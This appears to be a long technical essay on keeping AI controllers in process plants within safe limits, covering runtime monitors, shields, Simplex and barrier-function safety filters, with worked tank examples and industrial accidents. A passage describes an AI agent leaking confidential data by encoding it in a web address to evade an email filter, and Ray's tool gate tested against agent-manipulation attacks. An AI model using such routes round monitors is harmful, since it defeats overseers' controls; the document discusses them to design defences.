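An assessment describes the AI, its tools and the plant at one point in time. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) argues that later changes tend to separate what a system can do from what its rules cover. Its capabilities depend on how it is built, while the rules' coverage depends on policies, checks and monitoring. Different teams maintain the system and its rules, and change them at different times. As a result, some capabilities have no rule, which creates risk, and some rules concern capabilities the system does not have, which McCann calls "governance theater".

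The argument fits AI agents well. As McCann acknowledges, a conventional web server gains new capabilities only when someone updates its code. A language model can combine its tools in ways its designers did not anticipate, and every new tool adds more combinations. McCann also calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the routes through which an agent can act, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent actions takes a route the monitor misses.

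A plant with fixed valves is more like the web server. The tank's AI can influence the liquid only through the inlet valve, and replacing a small neural network with a large language model does not add another valve. Engineers can list every valve, pump and heater that the AI can reach and program a limit for each into the PLC. McCann recommends a similar arrangement for software, in which programs can only request actions and a single gateway carries out or rejects each request. The 63% figure does not apply to such a plant, because the AI's commands do not take a new, random route each time. If every command passes through the PLC, the PLC can check every one. McCann adds that such a gateway enforces whatever rule it is given, including a bad one.

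Even with fixed valves, engineers can put a limit on every valve but cannot inspect every possible sequence of settings. McCann puts the number of sequences at around M^(NK) for N tools with M possible settings over K steps. Ten valves that can each be open or closed at each of six steps give 2^60 sequences, or about a billion billion.

A plant's valves can also change during its life. At the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, two heat exchangers called reboilers heated a distillation column. A relief valve at the top of the column protected both of them against excess pressure. In 2001 Williams added valves so that one reboiler could run while workers cleaned the other. According to CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), the company did not foresee that these valves could also cut a reboiler off from the relief valve. For 12 years the plant had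 a new capability without protection to match, which is McCann's gap in a plant without any AI.

Process companies use a procedure called management of change to review the hazards of a modification before making it. Williams carried it out poorly, and IChemE reports that a new type of high-level switch was fitted at Buncefield without any such review.

A similar procedure could apply to AI components. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested one on a simulated robot arm with replaceable software modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. New versions of the modules arrived in six rounds. They compared a system that kept its original modules, one that installed every new version immediately, and one that checked each new version before installing it.

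The checks tested whether the new version still fitted the rest of the software, whether the existing rules still covered its permissions, whether its behaviour had become worse, and whether the system could still recover from a failure. The new version then ran in an isolated test environment, and afterwards in shadow mode, where it received the same live inputs as the old version but did not control the arm. Once the new version took control, the system kept monitoring it and could restore the old one. The results are averages from the last round of 15 runs. An unsafe activation means a newly installed version led to unsafe behaviour.

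| | Original modules | Immediate replacement | Checked replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Rule violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

In a separate test, the initial checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 sound ones. The six faulty versions that passed were borderline cases, which Qin and colleagues leave to the later stages. Shadow mode caught 40% of the problems found before activation, including unstable retries that the isolated tests missed. When the researchers disturbed the sensors, objects and motors after activation, restoring the old version succeeded in about 80% of attempts.

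On average, immediate replacement raised the success rate by 7.4 percentage points over the original modules, while checked replacement raised it by only 1.9. These averages seem to contradict Qin and colleagues' claim that checking preserves most of the benefit of the upgrades, but both gains are uncertain because the results vary so much between runs. The reduction in unsafe activations is statistically much clearer. However, the researchers built the faulty versions themselves, mostly around the same four points that their checks examine, so the checks might do worse on faults that nobody anticipated. The protocol also describes 5 runs and 8 rounds, which doesn't match the experiment's size given elsewhere in the paper.

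Shadow mode also can't show how a new controller's commands would change a process plant over time, because the plant doesn't carry them out. Suppose a new controller tends to let slightly too much liquid into the tank. In shadow mode, the old controller keeps the level at 2.0 m, and each of the new controller's commands looks reasonable. The level starts to creep up only after the new controller takes over.

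### Permitted steps in a dangerous sequence

The valves at Geismar did no harm until a particular combination of steps occurred. On 13 June 2013, an operations supervisor was investigating why less hot water was flowing through the working reboiler. The spare reboiler, out of service for 16 months, contained liquid propane, and closed valves separated it from the column and the relief valve. CSB concluded that the supervisor probably opened the hot-water valves on the spare. The propane warmed and expanded but could not escape. About three minutes later, the vessel ruptured at a pressure between 46 and 84 bar. The explosion and fire killed two employees, and 167 workers reported injuries.

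Closing the valves on a spare reboiler and sending hot water through a working one were both normal practice. The danger came from sending hot water through a reboiler that was closed off and full of liquid. Williams had not analysed the hazards of that day's work or written a procedure for it.

A mechanism that compared each command only with the last few would not have prevented this, because the reboiler had gone out of service too long before. A suitable interlock would have checked the current valve positions and allowed hot water into a reboiler only while the reboiler had an open path to the relief valve. That requires position sensors on the valves, including manual ones.

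The interlocks on Bayer's residue treater used the same principle. Operators had to fill the vessel with solvent, start the circulation, heat the solvent, and only then add methomyl. The interlocks measured pressure, circulation and temperature before allowing the feed valve to open, rather than recording whether operators had completed these steps. If the operators had left the interlocks on, they would have blocked a cold start whatever its cause.

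McCann describes a similar sequence in software. An AI agent is allowed to query a database and browse the web, while a filter checks its outgoing emails for confidential data. The agent retrieves confidential data from the database, puts it into a web address and opens that address, so the data leaves the company without passing through the filter. In the tank plant, an agent might use one tool to close the outlet for cleaning and another to open the inlet fully.

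If engineers limit only individual commands, a runtime mechanism can enforce every limit and still let a sequence of permitted commands overflow the tank, because the set of limits is incomplete. A limit on the tank's level covers such sequences too. At Geismar, the corresponding limit was on pressure. The column had a relief valve to enforce it, but a closed valve cut the spare reboiler off from that relief valve.

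## Which rules can a runtime mechanism enforce?

At Geismar, a runtime mechanism such as an interlock could have enforced the rule "admit hot water only while the reboiler has an open path to the relief valve", but no such mechanism could have enforced "the relief valve never jams". The theory for distinguishing enforceable rules from unenforceable ones covers discrete events, such as a valve opening or an alarm sounding. Limits on continuous quantities, such as temperature, need further mathematics.

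### Blocking

The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked what a mechanism can enforce if it follows a program step by step and stops it just before a violation. Such a monitor has no information about what the program would do next or might have done instead. Schneider derives three conditions that any enforceable rule must meet:

1. The rule judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
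2. If the beginning of a run breaks the rule, nothing that happens later can make up for it.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. In symbols, if a run σ breaks the rule *G*, there is a number *i* such that the first *i* steps of σ, followed by any continuation τ, also break *G*. In this technical sense, whether a rule is a safety property does not depend on whether it protects people. "The AI never moves the same valve twice in a minute" is a safety property, but "the reactor is eventually cooled" is not.

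"Open the feed only after the vent is confirmed open" is a safety property, because a violation is complete the moment the feed opens. A monitor for it needs two states. It starts in "not confirmed", where it blocks every command to open the feed. When the vent's position switch signals that the vent is open, the monitor moves to "confirmed" and lets the command through. A signal that the vent has closed moves it back to "not confirmed".

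Schneider uses a monitor of almost the same form to stop a program from sending messages after it has read a file. That monitor would have stopped McCann's agent from sending out confidential data inside a web address, but only if whoever wrote the rule had thought to count opening an address as sending. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule has to cover them all. Similarly, the feed in a plant might also enter through a bypass line or a valve with a handwheel.

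Several blocking monitors can run side by side and together enforce all their rules. Engineers can also enforce a stricter rule than they need, but this blocks some harmless behaviour, and the strictest possible rule would prevent the plant from ever starting.

### Inserting, delaying and replacing commands

"The reactor is eventually cooled" is a liveness property because it requires something good to happen but sets no deadline. However long the reactor has been hot, it could still cool down later, so a monitor can never detect a violation. A monitor that can only block commands also can't make the AI send the cooling command.

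A deadline turns the rule into a safety property. "The reactor is cooled within 10 minutes" is definitely broken if the reactor is still hot after the tenth minute. Blocking still doesn't help, because a monitor cannot stop time, as Schneider points out for a similar rule about waiting times. Stopping the AI would leave the reactor hot. The mechanism must be able to send the cooling command itself. If cooling takes 6 minutes, it must send the command by the end of the fourth minute. Many trips in process plants work this way.

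A monitor that can hold commands back and release them later can enforce some rules that set no deadline. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) gives the example "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The monitor holds each payment until the program has sent the confirmation, then releases both. In a plant, a monitor could hold the command to add one reactant until the AI has sent the command to add the other. This works only while the reactant is still in its tank, because software cannot take it back out of the reactor. The plant's state may also have changed by the time the monitor releases the command.

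In software, both Schneider and Ray find that replacing bad commands with good ones does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules, because a mechanism that could replace a command could also have blocked it. Replacement matters more in a plant. If a controller sends "heat" every second, the monitor needs to replace that command with "cool", because the reactor stays hot if the monitor only discards it.

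### Events that no mechanism can prevent

"The pump never fails" is a safety property, since a failure happens at a definite moment. But no command precedes the failure, so a monitor has nothing to block. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham dealt with this problem in the 1980s in their theory of supervisory control, which describes a plant by the sequences of events it can produce. A supervisor can disable controllable events, such as starting a pump or opening a valve, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a pump failing or an outlet blocking.

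A rule is controllable if, after any sequence of events that obeys the rule, no uncontrollable event that could come next would break it. Ramadge and Wonham write this as K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄, where K̄ contains the permitted sequences and their beginnings, Σᵤ contains the uncontrollable events, and L contains every sequence the plant can produce. If a pump can fail whenever it is running, a supervisor can only guarantee "the pump never fails" by never starting the pump.

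The theory also identifies, for any rule, the least restrictive version that a supervisor can enforce. That version can be useful, such as when the supervisor has to stop the inflow earlier to prevent an overflow. But it can also be absurd, as with the pump. If the vent can fall shut by itself, a supervisor can guarantee that "the feed is never open while the vent is closed" only by never opening the feed, even though this rule looks almost identical to the enforceable one about the vent. Engineers would more sensibly require the feed to close within, say, 5 seconds of the vent closing, and build a vessel that can withstand 5 seconds of feed with the vent closed.

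Basin and co-authors (2012) later drew the same distinction in security research, refining Schneider's theory by separating actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

### How a shield is computed

A shield is a runtime enforcer that a program computes from a formal rule and a model of the plant. Many older enforcers intervene only when the system is about to break the rule. According to *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), that can be too late for a physical system, which also keeps moving while the enforcer calculates.

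In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) show how to compute a shield that acts early enough. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. The tank must not overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

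They treat the problem as a game between the enforcer and the plant. In every turn, the enforcer picks a valve setting and the plant responds with any flow that the model allows. The plant has no intentions, of course, but treating it as an opponent makes the result hold in the worst case. In whole litres, the calculation works backwards from the overflow:

1. Every state with 100 litres or more is lost.
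2. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, up to 2 litres may enter while none leaves. With that second still to come, 98 litres or more is also lost.
3. With two such seconds to come, 96 litres is lost, and with three, 94 litres.
4. Opening the valve commits the tank to three seconds of inflow. The shield therefore forbids opening it at 94 litres or more.
5. Closing the valve commits the tank to three seconds without inflow, in which up to 3 litres may leave. The shield therefore forbids closing it below 4 litres.
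6. The program repeats this until it finds no more lost states. The states that remain form the winning region, and the shield allows every command that is certain to keep the tank inside it.

The whole game has 602 states, and an ordinary desktop computer produced the shield in less than a second. A simpler check that looked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, since the level could reach at most 99. One second later, every option would either risk an overflow or break the rule on valve wear, so the shield has to act earlier, well before anything looks wrong.

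The shield's guarantee holds only while the plant behaves like the model. The enforcer has to succeed only against flows in the model. If 3 litres a second, a flow outside the model, entered the hot-water tank, the enforcer would count as the winner of the game, and the shield would guarantee nothing from then on.

A shield can either give the controller a list of safe commands to choose from or correct the command after the controller has chosen. Engineers can install it before or after training, and the timing affects performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a simulation of one car following another, the penalty the controller was trained to minimise was 39% lower when the shield was active during training than when it was added afterwards. A controller trained without the shield can come to depend on unsafe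 commands, which the shield has to keep correcting. For an industrial oil pump, the most detailed shield calculation took more than five hours. Tests of the resulting shields found no unsafe runs, but the method samples the plant's behaviour instead of covering all of it, so this is strong statistical evidence rather than a proof.

The size of the game is the main practical obstacle, since it grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the model. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a chemical plant with ten connected production units. Computing one shield for the whole plant was infeasible, but they computed separate shields for the units in less than a second. One unit must never run empty, but its outside supplier cannot always meet the demand, so its shield can only succeed if the units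 upstream don't run empty either. The researchers therefore gave every unit the same rule, and each shield relies on the shields upstream. If an operator switched one off, the guarantee for the units downstream would lapse too.

The best controllers with shields ran this plant at a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best without shields. Most of that gain probably came from training the controllers one unit at a time, because a shielded controller trained on all the units together had a cost of 292.

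### A mine pump with and without a shield

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison. A simulated controller runs a pump that drains a mine. The pump has to run after the water gets high, and it has to stay off after methane appears because the pump could ignite the gas. The rules assume that high water and methane never occur together. After 200,000 training steps, the researchers tested the controllers in a mine where the two can occur together.

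In the table, success means keeping the rules, and a score closer to zero is better. The results for learning controllers are averages of 10 runs.

| Controller | Success in training | Success in the changed mine | Score in the changed mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learned with the rules as training constraints, no shield | 100% | 1% | −691 |
| Learned, fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
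| Learned, self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Not learned, computed from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

The unshielded controller earned the best score but broke the rules. Training with constraints and the fixed shield both worked until the mine changed. When water and methane were both high, one rule required the pump to run and the other required it to stay off, so the fixed shield let the controller's command through. Such conflicts arise only when a rule requires an action, because a monitor can always satisfy rules that only block by blocking more.

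The self-repairing shield detects that an assumption has failed, pauses the controller and weakens the assumption to fit what happened. If the enforcer can no longer guarantee the rules under the weaker assumption, the program weakens the rules as well. Here it dropped the requirement to run the pump after high water when methane is present. The 100% in the table refers to these weaker rules, which can be satisfied even if the mine floods. Most engineers would also choose a flood over an explosion, but they would want to make that choice themselves, in advance.

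Georgescu and colleagues also added the liveness rule "high water is eventually cleared". No shield could exist for this rule without a further assumption, because methane might never go away, so they had to assume that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row. Even then, the shield only ensures that clearing the water remains possible, and does not force the controller to clear it.

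Training without a shield also leaves some violations in network defense. *BALLAST* (2026) trains a program to defend industrial control networks by changing their configuration. Without a shield, the program committed up to 12 violations per episode early in training and two or three later on. The shield blocked about 10% of the trained program's choices.

### Rules for AI agents that use tools

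Ray's theory concerns a gate between a language-model agent and its tools, which allows or blocks each call before it takes effect. If the gate must never interfere with an agent that follows the rules, it can enforce exactly those safety properties for which its memory is enough to tell whether the sequence of calls so far is acceptable. For example, to enforce a daily cap on payments to each recipient, the gate must store a running total for each recipient. To enforce a cap on the reactant in each batch, it would have to store a running total for each batch.

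Ray also asks whether a computer can check such rules for mistakes, in particular whether it can tell if a rule could ever block anything. For caps and similar rules, whose totals only go up, a program can always find the answer, though it may take a long time. If a rule language allows even two totals that can go down as well as up, no program can answer the question in every case. Plant engineers who want to check their rules automatically therefore have a reason to keep the language simple.

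The exact result assumes that the gate receives correct facts. A position switch on a vent is usually right, but deciding whether an email contains private data takes judgement, and another language model may have to do it. Ray tested such a gate in 949 simulated runs in which attackers tried to manipulate an agent. The stricter of two gates reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs. It also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but five succeeded only with it, which Ray takes as evidence that blocking changes what the agent does next.

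Ray assumes that a blocked action has no external effect, so blocking is always a safe default. This works for an agent sending an email, but it fits industrial plants badly because a reactor gets hotter when its cooling command is blocked.

### Which boundaries stay with design

A rule can be enforceable in theory but still be a poor choice for a runtime mechanism. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) proposes four conditions for using a runtime mechanism. It must be able to detect the trigger before the action takes effect, the rule must be determinate, the plant or business must be able to tolerate the intervention, and a later review must be too late to prevent the harm. Koch bases these conditions on earlier research and a hypothetical purchasing agent, not on experiments. For that agent, "order only from approved vendors" meets the conditions, but "rank suppliers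 fairly" does not.

Applied to process plants, the conditions might sort rules like this:

| Condition | A plant rule that meets it | One that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Observable trigger | Feed stays shut until the vent's switch reports "open" | Methomyl stays below 1%, when the laboratory needs over an hour |
| Determinate rule | At most 500 kg of reactant per batch | Heat the reactor with due care |
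| Tolerable intervention | Close the feed valve | Stop the only cooling pump |
| Harm too late to undo | No release of toxic gas | No batch slightly off colour |

A limit can be vital even if a runtime mechanism can't enforce it. The methomyl limit at Bayer was one example. A faster instrument could have made it enforceable. Without one, engineers would have had to make the vessel safe at higher concentrations or keep less methomyl in the process.

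Protection against events that the controller can't prevent also has to come from the design. To guard against a failed pump, engineers can install a second one or choose a reaction that stops by itself when cooling is lost. Design also has to address harm that develops faster than the equipment can respond. If a runaway reaction can burst a vessel in 2 seconds and the shut-off valve takes 5, no rule about the valve will help, and the vessel has to be stronger or hold less. A goal without a deadline, such as "every batch eventually gets finished", depends on enough capacity and a sensible schedule.

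Design can also make runtime rules easier to enforce, or unnecessary. Koch notes that a list of approved vendors is much easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools. A controller with no connection to the outlet valve needs no rule about closing it. Design can make a shield's assumptions hold too. For example, a narrow enough inlet pipe limits the flow into the hot-water tank to 2 litres a second without software.

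## How does a safety filter keep a process within its limits?

A safety filter sits between the controller and the plant and handles quantities that change continuously, such as levels, pressures and temperatures. It passes a command if the process could still recover afterwards, and otherwise corrects or replaces it. A shield does a similar job using a model with separate states, such as whole litres and whole seconds.

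Some F-16 fighter aircraft carry such a filter. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system detected that it was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce filters whose design does not depend on whether the commands come from a person, a conventional program or a neural network.

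### Permitted states and safe states

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the permitted states, in which the process is within its limits now, from the safe set, in which some available control action can keep it there. They give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is in a permitted state because it has not hit the wall yet, but it is outside the safe set because braking cannot prevent the crash.

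The tank has such states too. Its permitted states are all those with a level of at most 3.0 m. Whether a state is also safe depends on the inflow *q* as well as the level *L*, because the inlet valve needs time to close. If the valve responds at once, closing it from an inflow of *q* takes 200*q* seconds. The average inflow during that time is *q*/2, so another 100*q*² cubic metres enter and raise the level by 50*q*² metres. With the outlet blocked, a state is therefore safe only if

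*L* + 50*q*² ≤ 3.0.

At full inflow, this gives a limit of 2.5 m, as before. At half the full inflow, the limit is 2.875 m, and the tank is safe up to 3.0 m only with the valve closed. A level of 2.9 m with the valve fully open is permitted but not safe.

To prove that a controller keeps the process inside some region, engineers show that the region is invariant, which means that a process that starts in it never leaves. A theorem by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo reduces this to a check on the boundary. Engineers describe the region by a function *h* that is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The region is invariant if *h* is not falling at any point on the boundary:

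d*h*/d*t* ≥ 0 wherever *h* = 0.

The interior needs no check, because a quantity that changes continuously cannot get out without crossing the boundary.

For the tank, *h* = 3.0 − *L* − 50*q*². Suppose the tank is on the boundary with its outlet blocked, and the valve closes at full speed, cutting the inflow by 0.005 cubic metres per second every second. The rising level lowers *h* by *q*/2 per second, and the falling inflow raises it by the same amount, so *h* stays at zero and the level reaches 3.0 m just as the valve shuts. If liquid also leaves through the outlet, *h* rises. But if the valve stays where it is, nothing offsets the rising level, and the tank leaves the region. Whether a region is invariant therefore depends on the controller, which here has to close the valve.

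The safe set is harder to compute for larger plants. Hess and colleagues describe Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which finds the whole safe set by solving a game between controller and disturbances, much as the shield calculation does. It usually works on a grid and, like the shield calculation, becomes too large as the number of quantities grows. With 100 grid points for each quantity, the tank's two quantities need 10,000 points and a process with six needs a trillion. Engineers therefore often settle for a smaller region inside the safe set that they can prove invariant. The filter then intervenes in some states where it does not need to, which control engineers call conservativeness.

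### Switching to a backup controller

The simplest filter replaces the AI altogether when the process reaches the edge of the region. This is the idea of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and co-workers developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

1. The main controller runs the process. It can be a neural network, and the safety proof assumes nothing about it.
2. The backup controller is simpler, and engineers have proved that it keeps the process within its limits from any state in a certain region, called the recoverable region.
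3. The decision module checks each command before it goes out. If the process would still be in the recoverable region at the next check, the command passes. If not, the backup controller takes over.

Like a shield, a safety filter could act too late if it checks only that the next state is permitted, because physical systems have inertia (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*).

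The tank's backup controller closes the inlet valve. Suppose the valve starts to move 3 seconds after the order to close. At full inflow, 0.3 cubic metres enter during the delay and another 1.0 while the valve closes. Together they raise the level by 0.65 m, so the backup must take over at 2.35 m to keep the level from passing 3.0 m. If it waited until 3.0 m, the tank would need walls 3.65 m high.

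At a lower inflow the backup can wait longer, but the inflow may rise during the delay. The valve is still carrying out the AI's earlier commands, which may open it further. The inflow can rise from 0.04 to 0.055 cubic metres per second in 3 seconds. In that time 0.1425 cubic metres flows in, and another 0.3025 flows in while the valve closes. The level rises by about 0.22 m, so the backup must take over at about 2.78 m. If the filter's designers had assumed that the inflow stayed at 0.04, they would have set the takeover at 2.86 m and risked an overflow.

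| Inflow when the backup takes over (m³/s) | Highest level for the takeover |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2.98 m |
| 0.02 | about 2.90 m |
| 0.04 | about 2.78 m |
| 0.06 | about 2.62 m |
| 0.08 | about 2.42 m |
| 0.10 | 2.35 m |

These figures also have to be lowered to allow for the time between checks and for sensor error. If the module checks once a second, the level can rise by up to 0.05 m between checks, so at full inflow the switch has to happen once the level reaches 2.30 m. A sensor error of up to 0.02 m lowers that threshold to 2.28 m.

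A plain trip at 2.28 m would also keep the tank safe, and it needs no table. But it would shut the inlet at that level even when the inflow is very low, so an AI could never run the tank nearly full, even with good reason. The filter uses the extra measurement to intervene less.

Because the proof covers only the backup controller and the module, engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain the AI. A company that installs a new model every month would keep the filter's guarantee, although it would have to restart its record of failure-free hours each time. Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter should increase confidence in safety, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. If the main controller is poor, the backup would also be in control much of the time, and in this case the tank doesn't fill while the backup is in control.

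### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in control until a person re-enabled the main controller. An automatic return is more convenient, but it can cause chattering, in which control switches rapidly between the two. If the tank's filter returned control as soon as the level was a millimetre inside the boundary, an AI that kept requesting full inflow would trigger the next switch almost immediately, and the valve would wear out. A margin prevents this. If the AI regained control only when the level was below 2.0 m and the valve was closed, even the most aggressive commands would take at least 17 seconds to trigger another takeover. If the outlet is blocked, the level never falls that far and the backup stays in control.

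Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, add a way to return control from the backup to the neural network, and retrain the network while the backup is in control. During this time the network runs in shadow mode, where its commands are simulated but not carried out, and the training program penalises commands that would have taken the process out of the recoverable region. The network regains control when the process is far enough from the region's boundary, or when a simulation shows that the network would not trigger another switch to the backup soon.

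The researchers tested the design on a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 obstacles. The backup brakes, turns to a free direction and drives on. The filter switched to the backup in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers then ran the network without the filter from 1,000 starting points. Retraining had cut the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than the retraining, presumably because the retraining concentrated on situations the rover actually got into. Eight failures in 1,000 runs are still far too many for a process that can injure someone, so the retrained network still needs the filter.

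The second test, an artificial pancreas for people with diabetes, resembles a chemical process more closely. A controller can add insulin but can't take it out again, as with a reactant. The backup therefore has to switch off the pump well before blood sugar gets too low. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network, which triggered the backup in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600.

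A related experiment with a simulated pendulum shows that the result of retraining depends on which commands the network learns from. The finished network gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs when the training program had received only the safe replacement commands, and in none when the program had received the network's own unsafe commands with a penalty attached. If the training program has no record of the filter's corrections, the resulting AI can therefore depend on the filter to operate safely.

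Retraining during operation also means that the controller keeps changing after its assessment. The filter enforces its limits, but a retrained network could still ruin the product or wear out a pump while staying within them.

### Tests on small power grids

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies the design to equipment closer to what industry uses. A microgrid is a local power network, in this case with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controls the voltage at the solar panels, which must stay within 3% of 480 volts. The backup is a droop controller, a conventional type that adjusts the voltage in proportion to the power flow.

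The switching rule comes from a barrier certificate, a function *h* used to prove that the backup's region is invariant. At each step, the decision module uses the present value of *h* and its rates of change to estimate its value one control period later, then subtracts the largest possible error. The backup takes over if the result is zero or less, or if a voltage or current might leave the range for which the error bound is valid. These checks only require evaluating polynomials with 41 to 92 terms, so they fit into a control period of 3.2 milliseconds.

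A dummy controller that steadily raised the voltage was used to test whether the rule switches too early. Over 100 runs on an industrial power-system simulator, the filter switched after 127.4 steps on average, and the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2. The switch came about 9 milliseconds before the violation would have occurred, at 492.1 volts with a limit of 494.4. For this system, then, the guarantee gives up little operating range.

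The neural network brought the voltage to its target faster than the droop controller, taking 68 to 81 milliseconds, depending on which sources were connected, compared with 102 to 116. It never triggered the backup in these runs. To provoke failures, the researchers searched for slightly altered measurements that mislead the network. From 100,000 starting states in each of three configurations, they found 8, 6 and 5 such cases. All of them led to voltage violations when the network ran alone, and the filter prevented every violation. Control returned to the network after 7 to 19 steps on average, depending on the configuration and the margin required for the return.

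The simulated voltages differed from the mathematical model's by 0.04% to 0.12% on average and by at most 0.21%, because the model leaves out transmission-line dynamics. The 2022 proof does not account for this difference. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025) extends the method to models with a known error bound and to equipment that changes between modes, such as a battery that charges and discharges. In its experiments, the switch also came only a few control periods before a violation. All of these tests were simulations, and each run in the earlier study lasted 10 seconds.

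### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A switch to the backup discards everything the AI was trying to do. A gentler filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. The usual tool is a control barrier function, which extends Nagumo's condition from the boundary into the interior of the region:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive number that the designers choose. Deep inside the region, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. At every step the filter solves a small optimisation problem: among the commands that satisfy the inequality and that the equipment can carry out, it finds the one closest to the AI's command. If the command enters the plant's equations linearly, this is a quadratic programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

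With one tank and one valve, the solution is a formula. Take *h* = 3.0 − *L*, the remaining height, and *α* = 0.05 per second. With the outlet blocked, an inflow of *q* lowers *h* by *q*/2 per second, so the inequality becomes

*q* ≤ 2 × 0.05 × (3.0 − *L*).

The filter passes the smaller of the AI's request and this cap. Up to 2.0 m, the cap is at least 0.10, the most the valve can deliver, so the filter changes nothing. At 2.6 m the cap is 0.04, so a request for 0.09 is cut to 0.04. At 2.9 m the cap is only 0.01. If the AI keeps requesting full inflow from 2.0 m on, the gap to 3.0 m shrinks by about 5% every second, so the level reaches 2.95 m after a minute but never reaches 3.0 m.

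This works only if the valve can close as fast as the cap falls. The cap falls fastest at 2.0 m, where the level rises by 0.05 m per second. The cap therefore falls by 0.005 cubic metres per second every second, which is exactly the valve's maximum closing rate and leaves no margin. Above 2.0 m the inflow is smaller and the cap falls more slowly, by 0.002 at 2.6 m. With *α* = 0.1 the filter would not have to intervene until the level reached 2.5 m, but the cap would then fall twice as fast as the valve can close, and the proof would no longer hold.

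The 3-second delay adds an error of up to 0.15 m, the most the level can rise in that time. If the tank fills at full inflow, the cap starts to fall at 2.0 m, but the valve doesn't move until 2.15 m. At that point the inflow is still 0.10, while the cap is 0.085. The level in this tank would still stay below 3.0 m, because the cap changes slowly compared with the delay, but showing this takes a separate calculation. It is simpler to replace 3.0 by 2.85 in the formula. The actual inflow then always stays below the original cap, even with the delay. The filter now reduces a request for 0.09 at 2.6 m to 0.025, and the tank can't be filled above 2.85 m.

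Finding a suitable *h* was easy here, but it is generally the hard part. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* says the method's main challenge is constructing a valid function when equipment has limited strength. Hess and colleagues describe an automatic technique that searches among polynomials, but it requires the plant's equations to be polynomials too. Reaction rates usually don't fit that form unless engineers approximate them.

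An AI can also respond badly to a filter's corrections. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) warn in *CBF-RL* that a controller trained without information about its filter can become too cautious. They filter the commands during training and reward the controller for staying away from the filter's limit. A humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter running. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, also train the controller to rely less on the filter, but keep the filter in operation. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, their system had no violations and performed at least as well as an unrestricted controller. Keeping the filter is the better choice for a plant with serious hazards, because without it the limit is enforced only at design time, through the controller's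 training.

### Keeping a recovery plan ready

Both kinds of filter described so far need a safe region that engineers have worked out in advance. A predictive filter works out most of that region during operation. At each step, it searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the AI's command, keeps the process within all limits, and ends in a small region known to be safe. If it finds one, it sends the first command and repeats the search at the next step. The process can enter any state from which such a sequence exists, so the region known in advance can be very small. For the tank, it can be the states where the valve is closed and the level is at most 3.0 m.

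Suppose the tank is at 2.6 m with a blocked outlet and a steady inflow of 0.05, and the AI requests 0.09. Each second, the filter simulates one more second of opening followed by an order to close, including the 3-second delay.

| Request | Highest level if the valve then closes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First second of opening | 2.85 m | Pass |
| Second | 2.91 m | Pass |
| Third | 2.97 m | Pass |
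| Fourth | 3.04 m | Reject |

After the fourth request, the filter carries out the plan it found in the third second, and the level stops at 2.97 m. The barrier function would have cut the inflow from the start.

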